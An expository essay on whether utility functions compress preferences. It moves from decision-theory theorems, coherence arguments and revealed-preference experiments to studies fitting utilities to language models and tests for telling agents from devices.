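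The regularity is much like the one in the flats example. Each outcome adds to a gamble's value in proportion to its probability, whatever else the gamble contains. Independence guarantees this. Some people violate independence in experiments, and their preferences need a longer description. Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for bets without stated probabilities, such as bets on a horse race. If an agent's preferences meet his conditions, they determine its probabilities as well as its utilities.

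The usual argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she favours. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this works only if there is always some amount she would pay for the next swap, however much she has already spent. It also gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may violate transitivity by being indifferent between each cup and the next but clearly preferring the first to the last.

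The theorem doesn't imply that agents who break its conditions will lose money. *There are no coherence theorems* defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy dominated by another available strategy, and denies that any such theorem exists. One critic replied that, by the same reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because people can question their assumptions too. The compression view doesn't depend on who is right, because three numbers describe the preferences of an agent that meets the conditions whether or not other agents get exploited.

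The orthodox interpretation of these theorems suits the compression view well. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) explains that this interpretation treats preferences as fundamental, and utilities and probabilities as mathematical constructs out of them. On this interpretation, to have a certain utility function is just to have preferences that fit it. Easwaran wanted to start with probabilities and utilities instead, and derive from them what an agent ought to prefer.

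He also gives an example of preferences that no utility function can reproduce. Someone entering heaven chooses how good each of infinitely many days will be, as a whole number. She prefers one sequence of days to another if it is higher on all but finitely many days. Suppose a utility function assigned each sequence a real number that matched these preferences. There is no best sequence, so there would be no highest number. Any set of real numbers without a highest member contains a countable list such that every member of the set is below something on the list. But for any countable list of sequences, we can build a sequence she prefers to everything on it, by making day $n$ better than day $n$ of each of the first $n$ sequences.

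The rule for these preferences takes one sentence to state, so a short description of preferences needn't be a utility function, even when the preferences are perfectly systematic.

### How many choices reveal a ranking

Regular preferences are also easier to learn. Suppose a person chooses one item from every possible menu drawn from a set of ten. There are 1,013 menus with at least two items, and an arbitrary list of choices from them takes about 2,290 bits to record. If she always picks the highest item on a single ranking, 22 bits are enough. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) call such a ranking a rationalising ordering. One exists only if her choices are consistent, meaning that when she picks an item from a menu, she still picks it after other items are removed.

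In *Learnability and rationality of choice* (2003), the mathematician Gil Kalai investigated how many of an agent's choices an observer has to see to predict her other choices. He used a standard from learning theory called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The observer sees her choices from menus drawn at random, then predicts her choices from further menus drawn in the same way. The standard allows him to be wrong on a small fraction of these, and it allows a small chance that his sample is misleading and he does worse.

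Kalai proved that the number of examples needed to learn choices based on a ranking grows at most in proportion to $N$, the number of alternatives. He also proved that no other class of choice functions is easier to learn, provided that relabelling the alternatives leaves the class unchanged.

A cruder argument shows how this relates to description length. Call a ranking bad if it gives the wrong choice on more than 10 per cent of menus. A bad ranking fits $t$ random examples with probability at most $0.9^t$. There are 3,628,800 rankings of ten alternatives, so the probability that any bad one fits all the examples is at most

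$$3{,}628{,}800 \times 0.9^t$$

This falls below 5 per cent at 172 examples. After that, the observer can adopt any ranking that fits and expect it to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. If he has to consider every possible choice function, the same calculation requires about 15,000 examples, which is useless because there are only 1,013 menus. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is the number of bits needed to name one. This argument gives a total that grows slightly faster than $N$, and Kalai's proof improves this to a total proportional to $N$.

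A ranking can be learned from few examples because a few choices can falsify it. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions that cannot falsify a theory, whatever the answers. Suppose an observer asks someone to choose between pairs drawn from five alternatives. If he asks about four pairs that link the alternatives in a chain, some ranking will fit any answers he gets. But any five pairs include a loop, and no ranking fits answers that go round it, as the stamp collector's do. With $N$ alternatives, the VC dimension of rankings is therefore $N-1$ for choices between pairs, and the number of random examples a learner needs grows in proportion to it.

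A short description doesn't always make exact prediction easy, however. Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, studied committees that decide by majority vote, and noted that his results also apply to one person who compares alternatives on several criteria. Suppose she ranks 100 alternatives on each of three criteria and, from any pair, chooses the one that ranks higher on at least two criteria. Her three rankings can be described in about 1,575 bits, yet in the worst case an observer has to see all 4,950 pairwise choices to be certain of every one. If she used a single ranking, 99 well-chosen examples would be enough, each comparing an alternative with the next one down.

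Salant's smallest illustration has five alternatives. Nine of the ten pairwise choices are known and fit the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the task is to predict the choice between 1 and 5. There are three criteria that produce the same nine choices but favour 5, even though the ranking suggests 1. Approximate prediction is much easier, because it again needs only a number of random examples proportional to $N$.

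With enough rankings, we can explain any choice. If a person has $N$ rankings, one with each of the $N$ alternatives at the top, then whatever she picks from a menu, we can say she used the ranking with that item at the top. This explanation fits every possible choice, so it doesn't help us predict what she will pick.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

Utility functions have the same problem if the outcomes are detailed enough. A common argument about advanced AI says that a system that doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy, so capable systems will come to look like maximisers and therefore pursue goals. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah raised the problem as an objection to the last step.

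Take any policy $\pi$, and let an outcome be a whole history $h$, including everything the agent does. Now define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ could have taken every action in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ is certain to score 1, and no policy can score more. Every policy therefore maximises the expectation of some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground, which maximises a function that returns 1 for whatever the creature actually does. Dennett's lectern, which can be described as wanting to stay where it is, is a similar example.

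The money pump no longer works if outcomes are histories. Owning stamp A after three swaps is then a different outcome from owning it at the start, so the collector's preferences never form a loop. Her utility function might count swaps, in which case she would be paying the dealer for something she wants.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content. It concerns preferences between all gambles over the outcomes, including a coin toss between two entire lives. If we could question an agent about all these gambles, its answers might well break the theorem's conditions. But behaviour reveals almost none of these preferences, because an agent lives through only one history and nobody can offer it a gamble between two others.

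Defining outcomes as states of the world at a single moment would bring the constraint back, but that definition is too strict, because someone who wants to keep a promise cares about what happened earlier as well as how things end up. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concluded that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than he had suggested. Its author later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relied on, but not in its general argument.

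### Why only a short utility function is informative

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but suggests that it overlooks the length of the program needed to predict behaviour. For example, two Python programs could predict a twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and picks the one that maximises the robot's utility function. The second program is longer and predicts no better. The post proposes that behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models the system as maximising expected utility.

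Describing a policy through the rigged function $U_\pi$ always takes longer than describing the policy alone. The definition of $U_\pi$ mentions $\pi$, so anyone who writes it out has to describe the policy and then add the instruction to maximise. By contrast, the goal of checkmate can be stated in a few lines, without listing any moves of the program that pursues it. Vanessa Kosoy's definition of an agent also penalises a utility function for its length.

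A shortest program doesn't label its parts, so someone still has to decide whether one of them is a utility function. Finding an agent inside a world-model is a similar problem, where programs that do the same thing can look completely different.

The post also gives a second version of its proposal, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. Shah replied that this proves too much if it is supposed to show that a system is dangerous. Many people without technical knowledge can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version that depends on the observer, but a weaker one to the version about the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what the laptop's owner knows.

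Another commenter doubted that the definition would be useful. To find out whether a maximiser is the best model of a system, we have to work out what the system does and compare it with what various maximisers would do. By then, we could answer any question about its behaviour directly. Kalai's result suggests a reply, since an observer can fit a short description to some of the behaviour and use it to predict the rest. But the PAC guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, so it doesn't extend to circumstances unlike any the observer has sampled, where predictions are often most valuable.

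Some things that people care about have no short utility function. "Never tell a lie" is a very short policy, but it would be long and strange as a utility function over the states of the world that result from speaking, because a lie and a true statement can have the same results. A person who follows such rules is easier to describe by her policy than by a utility function.

Physical limits do not exclude every policy that lacks a goal. A table of arbitrary responses to every sequence of 300 yes-or-no observations would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so any machine that exists must have a policy with a much shorter description. The twitching robot's policy meets this requirement, even though the robot has no goal.

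Selection is a better reason to expect short utility functions over outcomes. An animal that keeps running in circles wastes energy and will probably leave fewer descendants. Training that grades an AI system on its results also penalises pointless loops. The case for goal-directedness then depends on how a system came about, so the theorem alone can't establish it.

### Utility without complete worlds

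A utility function may be short in one vocabulary and very long in another. "She wants to turn left" is short only for someone who already has the concepts of cars, roads and turning. The same preference written as a function of particle positions would have to include instructions for recognising all three.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticised a view he called reductive utility, which requires this longer version. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a utility function assigns a number to each world, and a program can compute that number to any desired accuracy. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function must contain a detector for it.

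Demski's alternative starts from what the agent can think about. In a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the oncoming car turns left". Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, and there need not be any complete worlds, since it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail. The utilities only have to be consistent with one another. If events $X$ and $Y$ can't both happen, the utility of "$X$ or $Y$" has to be their average, weighted by probability:

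$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

With only eight possible worlds, this adds nothing to the ordinary theory. The worlds' probabilities and utilities determine the value of all 255 events one can form from them, and both approaches give the same answers. The two approaches differ when the list of worlds is infinite or the agent can't write it down.

Demski illustrates this with a button. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button, and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that computes the utility reads the string until it finds a 1. If every digit is 0, it reads forever and never returns −10. No program can avoid this, because a finite number of zeros doesn't exclude a 1 further along. Reductive utility therefore rules out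 these preferences, although they are easy to understand.

An agent that values events can handle them. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will never press the button, a 45 per cent chance that it will press it on the first day, 22.5 per cent on the second, and half as much on each later day. The button is then worth 8 to it at the start. After five days without a press, the chance that it ever will press the button has fallen to 22 per cent and the value to −5.6. After ten days, the value is −9.8. Each update takes only a little arithmetic, and the agent never has to evaluate a complete world. Pressing the button at once is worth 10, so the agent would press it immediately.

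According to a critical review of the post, this example is too convenient. Suppose instead that nature picks a random program at the start, and that the button goes down on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. A program can easily compute whether this happens on any particular day, but no program can compute the probability that it ever happens, which is the probability that a random program halts (Chaitin's constant). Valuing events doesn't help here, because the agent can't work out the probability it needs.

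The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Such functions can also leave an agent with no best policy. If the reward for pressing on day $t$ were $10 - 1/t$, waiting one more day would always be better, but waiting forever would be worst of all.

Demski preferred a version based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical and other claims under limited computation. This version lets the agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit. He admitted that if delay had some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing it would eventually press it. He considered this mistake coherent, but thought the people who built the agent might strongly object to it.

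The reviewer agreed that defining a utility function over fundamental physics is a bad idea, since the agent would have to rebuild it whenever its understanding of physics improved. But the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent states its events or how observations change their utilities. Another option is to keep the utility function but define it over a higher-level description of the world that includes things like people and cars. That would also keep the description short, as long as the higher-level terms still apply when the agent learns something new.

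Demski later wrote that he had combined three separable claims: agents can have beliefs directly about events, they can also have utilities directly for events, and uncomputable utility functions seem less strange once one accepts this. The example of the random program counts mainly against the third. The first two matter more for an embedded agent like Emmy, who has no complete description of her world to evaluate.

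## How well measured choices fit a utility function

A preference ordering is worth replacing with a utility function only if the choices behind it are regular. Economists and AI researchers have tested how regular real choices are by recording many choices by the same chooser and looking for one utility function that fits them all. A good fit is easy to over-interpret, because choices can be consistent without any short function predicting them, and even if a short function does predict them, the chooser may not use it to decide.

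### Purchases that contradict each other

Suppose someone divides a budget between a blue account and a red account, and a coin toss then decides which one pays out. In the first round she can have 100 points in blue, 50 in red, or any mixture on the straight line between them. She chooses 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round the prices are reversed, so she can have 50 points in blue, 100 in red, or any mixture on the line between them. She chooses 40 blue and 20 red.

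In the first round, she could have bought 40 blue and 20 red with only 80 per cent of her budget, but she chose 20 blue and 40 red, revealing that she prefers the second combination. In the second round, she revealed the opposite preference in the same way. No utility function that gives more points a higher value can fit both choices.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices from such budgets fits a utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of revealed preference. A cycle is a chain of any length in which each choice is revealed preferred to the next and the last to the first, and at least one rejected option would have left money unspent.

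Afriat later proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how closely a set of choices fits a utility function. A rejected option counts as evidence of a preference only if the chooser could have afforded it with a fraction $e$ of her budget, and the index is the largest $e$ at which no cycle remains. In the example it is 0.8, because with a fifth less to spend she could only just have afforded each rejected option. The two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so both of her choices amount to the same gamble between 20 and 40 points. Each time, she could have bought that gamble with 80 per cent of her budget, so she wasted the other fifth.

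### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this task to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices from budget lines that a computer drew at random. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account, and the person received 25 cents for every point in that account.

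The average index was 0.881, so removing a person's contradictions meant cutting their budgets by about 12 per cent on average. About 23 per cent of people had no contradictions, and 45 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested for treating someone as a utility maximiser.

These scores mean little without a comparison, because even careless choices often happen not to conflict. Choi and colleagues therefore simulated 25,000 choosers who picked random points on the budget lines. Their average score was 0.659, and all of them had at least one contradiction. More than half of the real people scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 per cent of the simulated choosers. On a scale that starts at 0.659, the average person was about two thirds of the way to perfect consistency.

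Another measure is the smallest number of choices that must be removed to leave no cycle. On average, 22.4 of the 25 choices remained, so one utility function can account for about nine tenths of a typical person's choices. This measure counts a slip of the mouse the same as a serious contradiction.

The efficiency index also seems to reflect something that lasts beyond the experiment. Choi and colleagues found that households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. This is a correlation, but it remained when they added further controls, such as past income.

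### A consistent chooser may have no short utility function

Afriat's theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but not that it is short. The standard construction gives the function a separate piece for each observed choice, built from that choice, so 25 choices can require 25 pieces. Written out, this function is longer than the list of choices. It resembles the rigged function $U_\pi$, which has the policy built into it. But every policy maximises some $U_\pi$, whereas all 25,000 random choosers failed Afriat's test.

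A utility function compresses choices only if it describes many of them with a few numbers. Choi and colleagues mention that many people's choices fit a preference ordering that treats the safe allocation, with equal points in both accounts, as special. Their study leaves out the details of those estimates, so its main figures measure how consistent the choices are, not how short a description of them could be.

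Sometimes the short function is obvious, but we learn little from it about what the person wants. Someone who always puts everything in blue scores a perfect 1, and her utility function is the number of blue points. But blue is often the more expensive account, and red is just as likely to pay out. Of the 1,182 people, 29 almost always chose the same end of the line.

To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and recalculated the index. In the example above, the second choice is the mirror image of the first, so the first choice alone would fail this test. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Adding choices can only lower the index, so 0.733 should not be compared with the earlier benchmark of 0.659.

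They also point out that people may choose consistently because they are following a simple rule to cope with a complex task. Their choices might then not reveal their true preference ordering.

### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in the answers of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model pairs of outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and presented each pair in both orders.

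A model may not give the same answer every time, so the researchers used a random-utility model, in which the value of an outcome fluctuates around an average. Each outcome has a mean utility $m$ and a variance $v$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the researchers divided the difference between the means by the typical size of the fluctuations:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

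The probability of choosing $x$ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, this falls to 69 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated these numbers from some of the comparisons and used them to predict others that they had held back. The predictions became steadily more accurate as the language models got larger, and the larger models' preferences also contained fewer cycles. For three outcomes picked at random, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if a coin toss decided every pair. Part of this trend may be due to larger models reading the questions more reliably, since random errors make any chooser look incoherent.

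Ranking the outcomes takes far fewer bits than recording the choice in every pair. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so a table of the preferred outcome in each pair takes 124,750 bits, while a single ranking takes about 3,770. If 6 per cent of the choices went against the ranking, listing these exceptions would add about 41,000 bits, bringing the total to 36 per cent of the table's length.

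Some of the outcomes allow a shorter description still. When they differ only in quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a country, the utilities often fit a logarithmic curve closely:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two numbers then give the utility of any quantity $N$ of a good $X$. From such curves, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They left out goods whose utilities fitted the curve badly, so the curves describe only the regular cases.

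They also tested whether the utilities extended to gambles, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would require. They measured each gamble's utility directly and compared it with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the winner of a future election.

The basic result holds for newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and four sets of outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and set. Three of the sets concerned numbers of people or animals saved, where a preference for larger numbers would make many choices easy to predict. Such a preference can't fully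 explain the result, because accuracy was still 92.1 per cent for the fourth set, political policies.

### Order, wording and forced choice

Many of the criticisms concern the way researchers ask for preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between 3,000 dollars and a car, it chose "A" whichever option came first. With 10,000 dollars it always chose the money, and with 1,000 dollars it always chose the car. They concluded that the model always picks "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities better at predicting other choices across a wide range of models.

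That interpretation fits the car example well, since 3,000 dollars lies between the amounts at which the preference is clear. But averaging would also make a model look indifferent if it had failed to compare the options at all. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which estimates what models would pay for particular features, still found an order bias in Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The bias in smaller models was too strong for the researchers to fit a choice model.

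The evidence on whether wording affects models' measured preferences is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these versions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found much less stability in five leading models' answers to 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between the countries in the human survey.

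These results needn't conflict, because a fitted utility combines many comparisons and so can be stable even when individual answers are not. But a stable utility is less useful for predicting a particular answer.

Forced choice is a more basic problem because it builds in completeness, one of the conditions for a utility function. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot answer that two lives are equally valuable. Khan and colleagues added an option to express indifference when they repeated the comparison of lives in different countries, and the ranking of countries did not replicate.

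The forced choices are still meaningful. A person may sincerely say that all lives matter equally and still lean towards saving someone in a poorer country when forced to choose. The fitted utilities would describe that lean correctly. But it would be a mistake to read an exchange rate of ten lives to one as a trade that the model would make when it had other options. For the compression view, the result means that a short description of forced choices may not describe choices in general.

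How well a utility function fits also depends on the form of the answer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined numerical judgments that models made on behalf of a person whose preferences they had read about. It tested whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the averages of these judgments, and found that none could. The judgments did not express the models' own preferences, so the finding doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, but it is a warning about method.

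Unlike the Dutch participants, the language models also received nothing for their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences rather than preferences revealed by what a model chooses to do. It cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who measured revealed preferences directly and found only moderate coherence, and Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that models often behave quite differently from what their reported values would suggest.

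### Does the model use the function?

Even a function that predicts choices perfectly might play no part in producing them. The strongest evidence that it does play a part comes from linear probes, simple formulas that read a quantity off a network's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to estimate the utility of each outcome, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A large model's internal activity therefore contains, in an accessible form, the information needed to rank the outcomes. But a probe might be detecting how good most people would consider an outcome, and the model might hold that information without acting on it. Settling this would require altering the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the choices change accordingly.

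Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. On open questions, it named its highest-utility option 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 30 per cent afterwards. The fitted utilities therefore help explain answers to open questions, though they leave most of this small model's answers unexplained.

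It is also unclear whose preferences the function describes. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as an American politician, its utilities changed. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. One network can evidently produce many coherent rankings, so its default ranking may belong to the character it is playing and not to the network as a whole.

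Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities affect how well a model performs. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered. For comparison, the researchers varied other parts of the prompt in the same way.

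| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no detectable difference. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

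The plea to work hard improved the models' results, but the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no prize. Both findings count against one possible defence of the utilities, which is that a maximiser would do its best for any outcome it valued at all, because extra effort has no downside for a language model. If that were right, the models would already have been doing their best without the plea, and they should have done better work for 1,000 lives than for no prize.

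The harmful outcomes, however, show that a stated consequence can change how well a model writes. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that training had probably taught the models to reject, and removed outright refusals before the judging. The weaker writing could therefore be a milder form of refusal, or the models may respond to very bad outcomes but not to differences among acceptable ones.

Other kinds of behaviour may follow the utilities more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, because of the cost, and they accept that preferences might motivate behaviour in settings they did not try.

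## Testing whether a system is better described as an agent

Even if a utility function predicts a language model's choices, a rule that mentions no goals might predict them just as well. In that case, the compression view would give no reason to call the model an agent. Two tests make this comparison explicit. One compares a goal with a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and the other compares it with uniform guessing.

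Both tests score predictions by the logarithm of their probability, in nats instead of bits. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds in a description's favour by about 2.7.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' rule to choose between a mechanical explanation and the intentional stance. Their observer can describe a system as a device, using a rule that gives its output after each history, or as an agent, using the function it optimises. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, is easier to describe as an agent. It only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. For a thermostat, the two descriptions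 are "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting", which are about equally simple.

The observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind of description, then divides each half among particular devices or particular goals. Let $M_d(y \mid x)$ be the average probability that the devices give to the outputs $y$ after the inputs $x$, and $M_g(y \mid x)$ the average that the goals give. The probability that the system is an agent is then

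$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move up, down, left or right. A device's move depends only on the contents of the cell in front of it and the direction of its last move, which gives 24 possible contexts and about $3 \times 10^{14}$ deterministic devices. An agent wants one of the four balloons, each with a prior probability of one quarter. It takes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a wrong one otherwise, and the observer treats every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

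Suppose the triangle moves right twenty times across open floor, straight to the red balloon. Averaged over $\varepsilon$, an agent that wants the red balloon makes twenty best moves in a row with probability 1/21. Multiplying by the prior for that goal gives 1/84. If the triangle is a device, the observer has to learn what it does in this context, so he gives the first move right a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on. The product is 1/1,771. The odds are therefore about 21 to 1 in favour of an agent, even though "keep going right" is a simple rule.

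### Six walks through the grid

For each of the six walks that Orseau and colleagues published, the table gives the length of each description in nats (shorter is better) and the resulting probability that the triangle is an agent.

| What the triangle did | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
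| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Headed for magenta, then went to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

Moving in circles around a loop of four cells uses only four contexts, with the same move in each every time, so the device formula gives about 18 nats for 25 steps. A plain list of the moves takes 1.39 nats per step, or 34.7 in total, and the description by goals is longer than that list.

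The walk to the blue balloon is more surprising. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed and still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. Few simple rules would have got it there, but an agent with a fairly high $\varepsilon$ could have. The test can therefore identify a system as an agent even when it pursues its goal inefficiently.

The triangle's walk along the walls looks purposeful, and an observer might say that it wants to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But the calculation showed only that the triangle was not pursuing a balloon. It did not compare the rule with the goal of avoiding walls, because that was not one of the four goals.

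Whether the walk that changes direction is better described as an agent depends on whether the observer assumes that agents can switch goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum pointed out in 2009 that people often switch goals halfway. Orseau and colleagues therefore let an agent drop its goal for another with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. A switch at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats to the agent description, but here it shortens the rest of the description by much more. Without switching, the agent description takes 92.14 nats, and the device description is much shorter.

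Neither description suits the random walk, because listing the moves would take 138.6 nats, less than either score. The test still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because the observer assumed it had to be either a device or an agent. A third option, such as "no description beats a plain list", would have scored better than both.

All these results depend on a short list of goals and a narrow class of devices. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that covers every computable device and, like AIXI, gives more weight to shorter programs. One such device is a planning procedure with a goal written into it, so the agent description can never beat the device description by more than the length of the planner, however long the observer watches. Penalising devices for their computing time would loosen that limit, but agents would still face no penalty for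 planning, and almost everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of the utility function twice as a possible correction. This could easily decide a borderline case such as the thermostat.

### What a single choice cannot reveal

*Discovering Agents* objects to compression because a binary decision leaves nothing to compress and because behaviour omits what a system would have done otherwise. Both objections apply to this test. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and always goes right, where the cheese is. The device description and the agent description both give the first choice a probability of one half, and both give the first forty choices together a probability of 1/41. Since the two descriptions always match, the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half however many choices the observer sees.

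The second objection uses the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour is optimal for minimising the flow of water, but it would sit in the same place if the pipe were wider, or if blocking the pipe increased the flow. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

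*Discovering Agents* uses this contrast to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different consequences. To test this, an observer has to intervene rather than just watch, by changing the consequences of the system's actions, letting the system find out, and seeing whether it behaves differently.

### Changing the consequences

The paper's own mouse stands on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose only with probability $p = 0.75$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

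$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that $q$ is 0.1. Choosing right now succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that knows this will go left. It will also go left if he leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so slippery that $p$ is 0.25. If he makes both changes, right is the better choice again.

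A causal model of this set-up has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. An arrow runs from each to the next. The method adds a mechanism variable for each one, specifying how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the one for position is the slipperiness $p$, and the one for getting the cheese is $q$. A change to a mechanism has to last over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, unlike picking the mouse up once and putting it on the right-hand square.

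The experimenter varies one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow from it to any mechanism that responds. In the mouse example, the experimenter draws arrows from both the ice and the cheese to the policy. These arrows show that the mouse adapts, but not what its goal is, since it might care about position for its own sake.

To find out, he breaks the link between position and cheese, for example by letting a coin toss decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is no later link to break, and the mouse keeps responding to $q$. Finally, he breaks the link between choice and position. The mouse then stops responding to $q$ too, because its choice no longer makes any difference.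 By this method, the choice counts as a decision and the cheese as what the decision is for.
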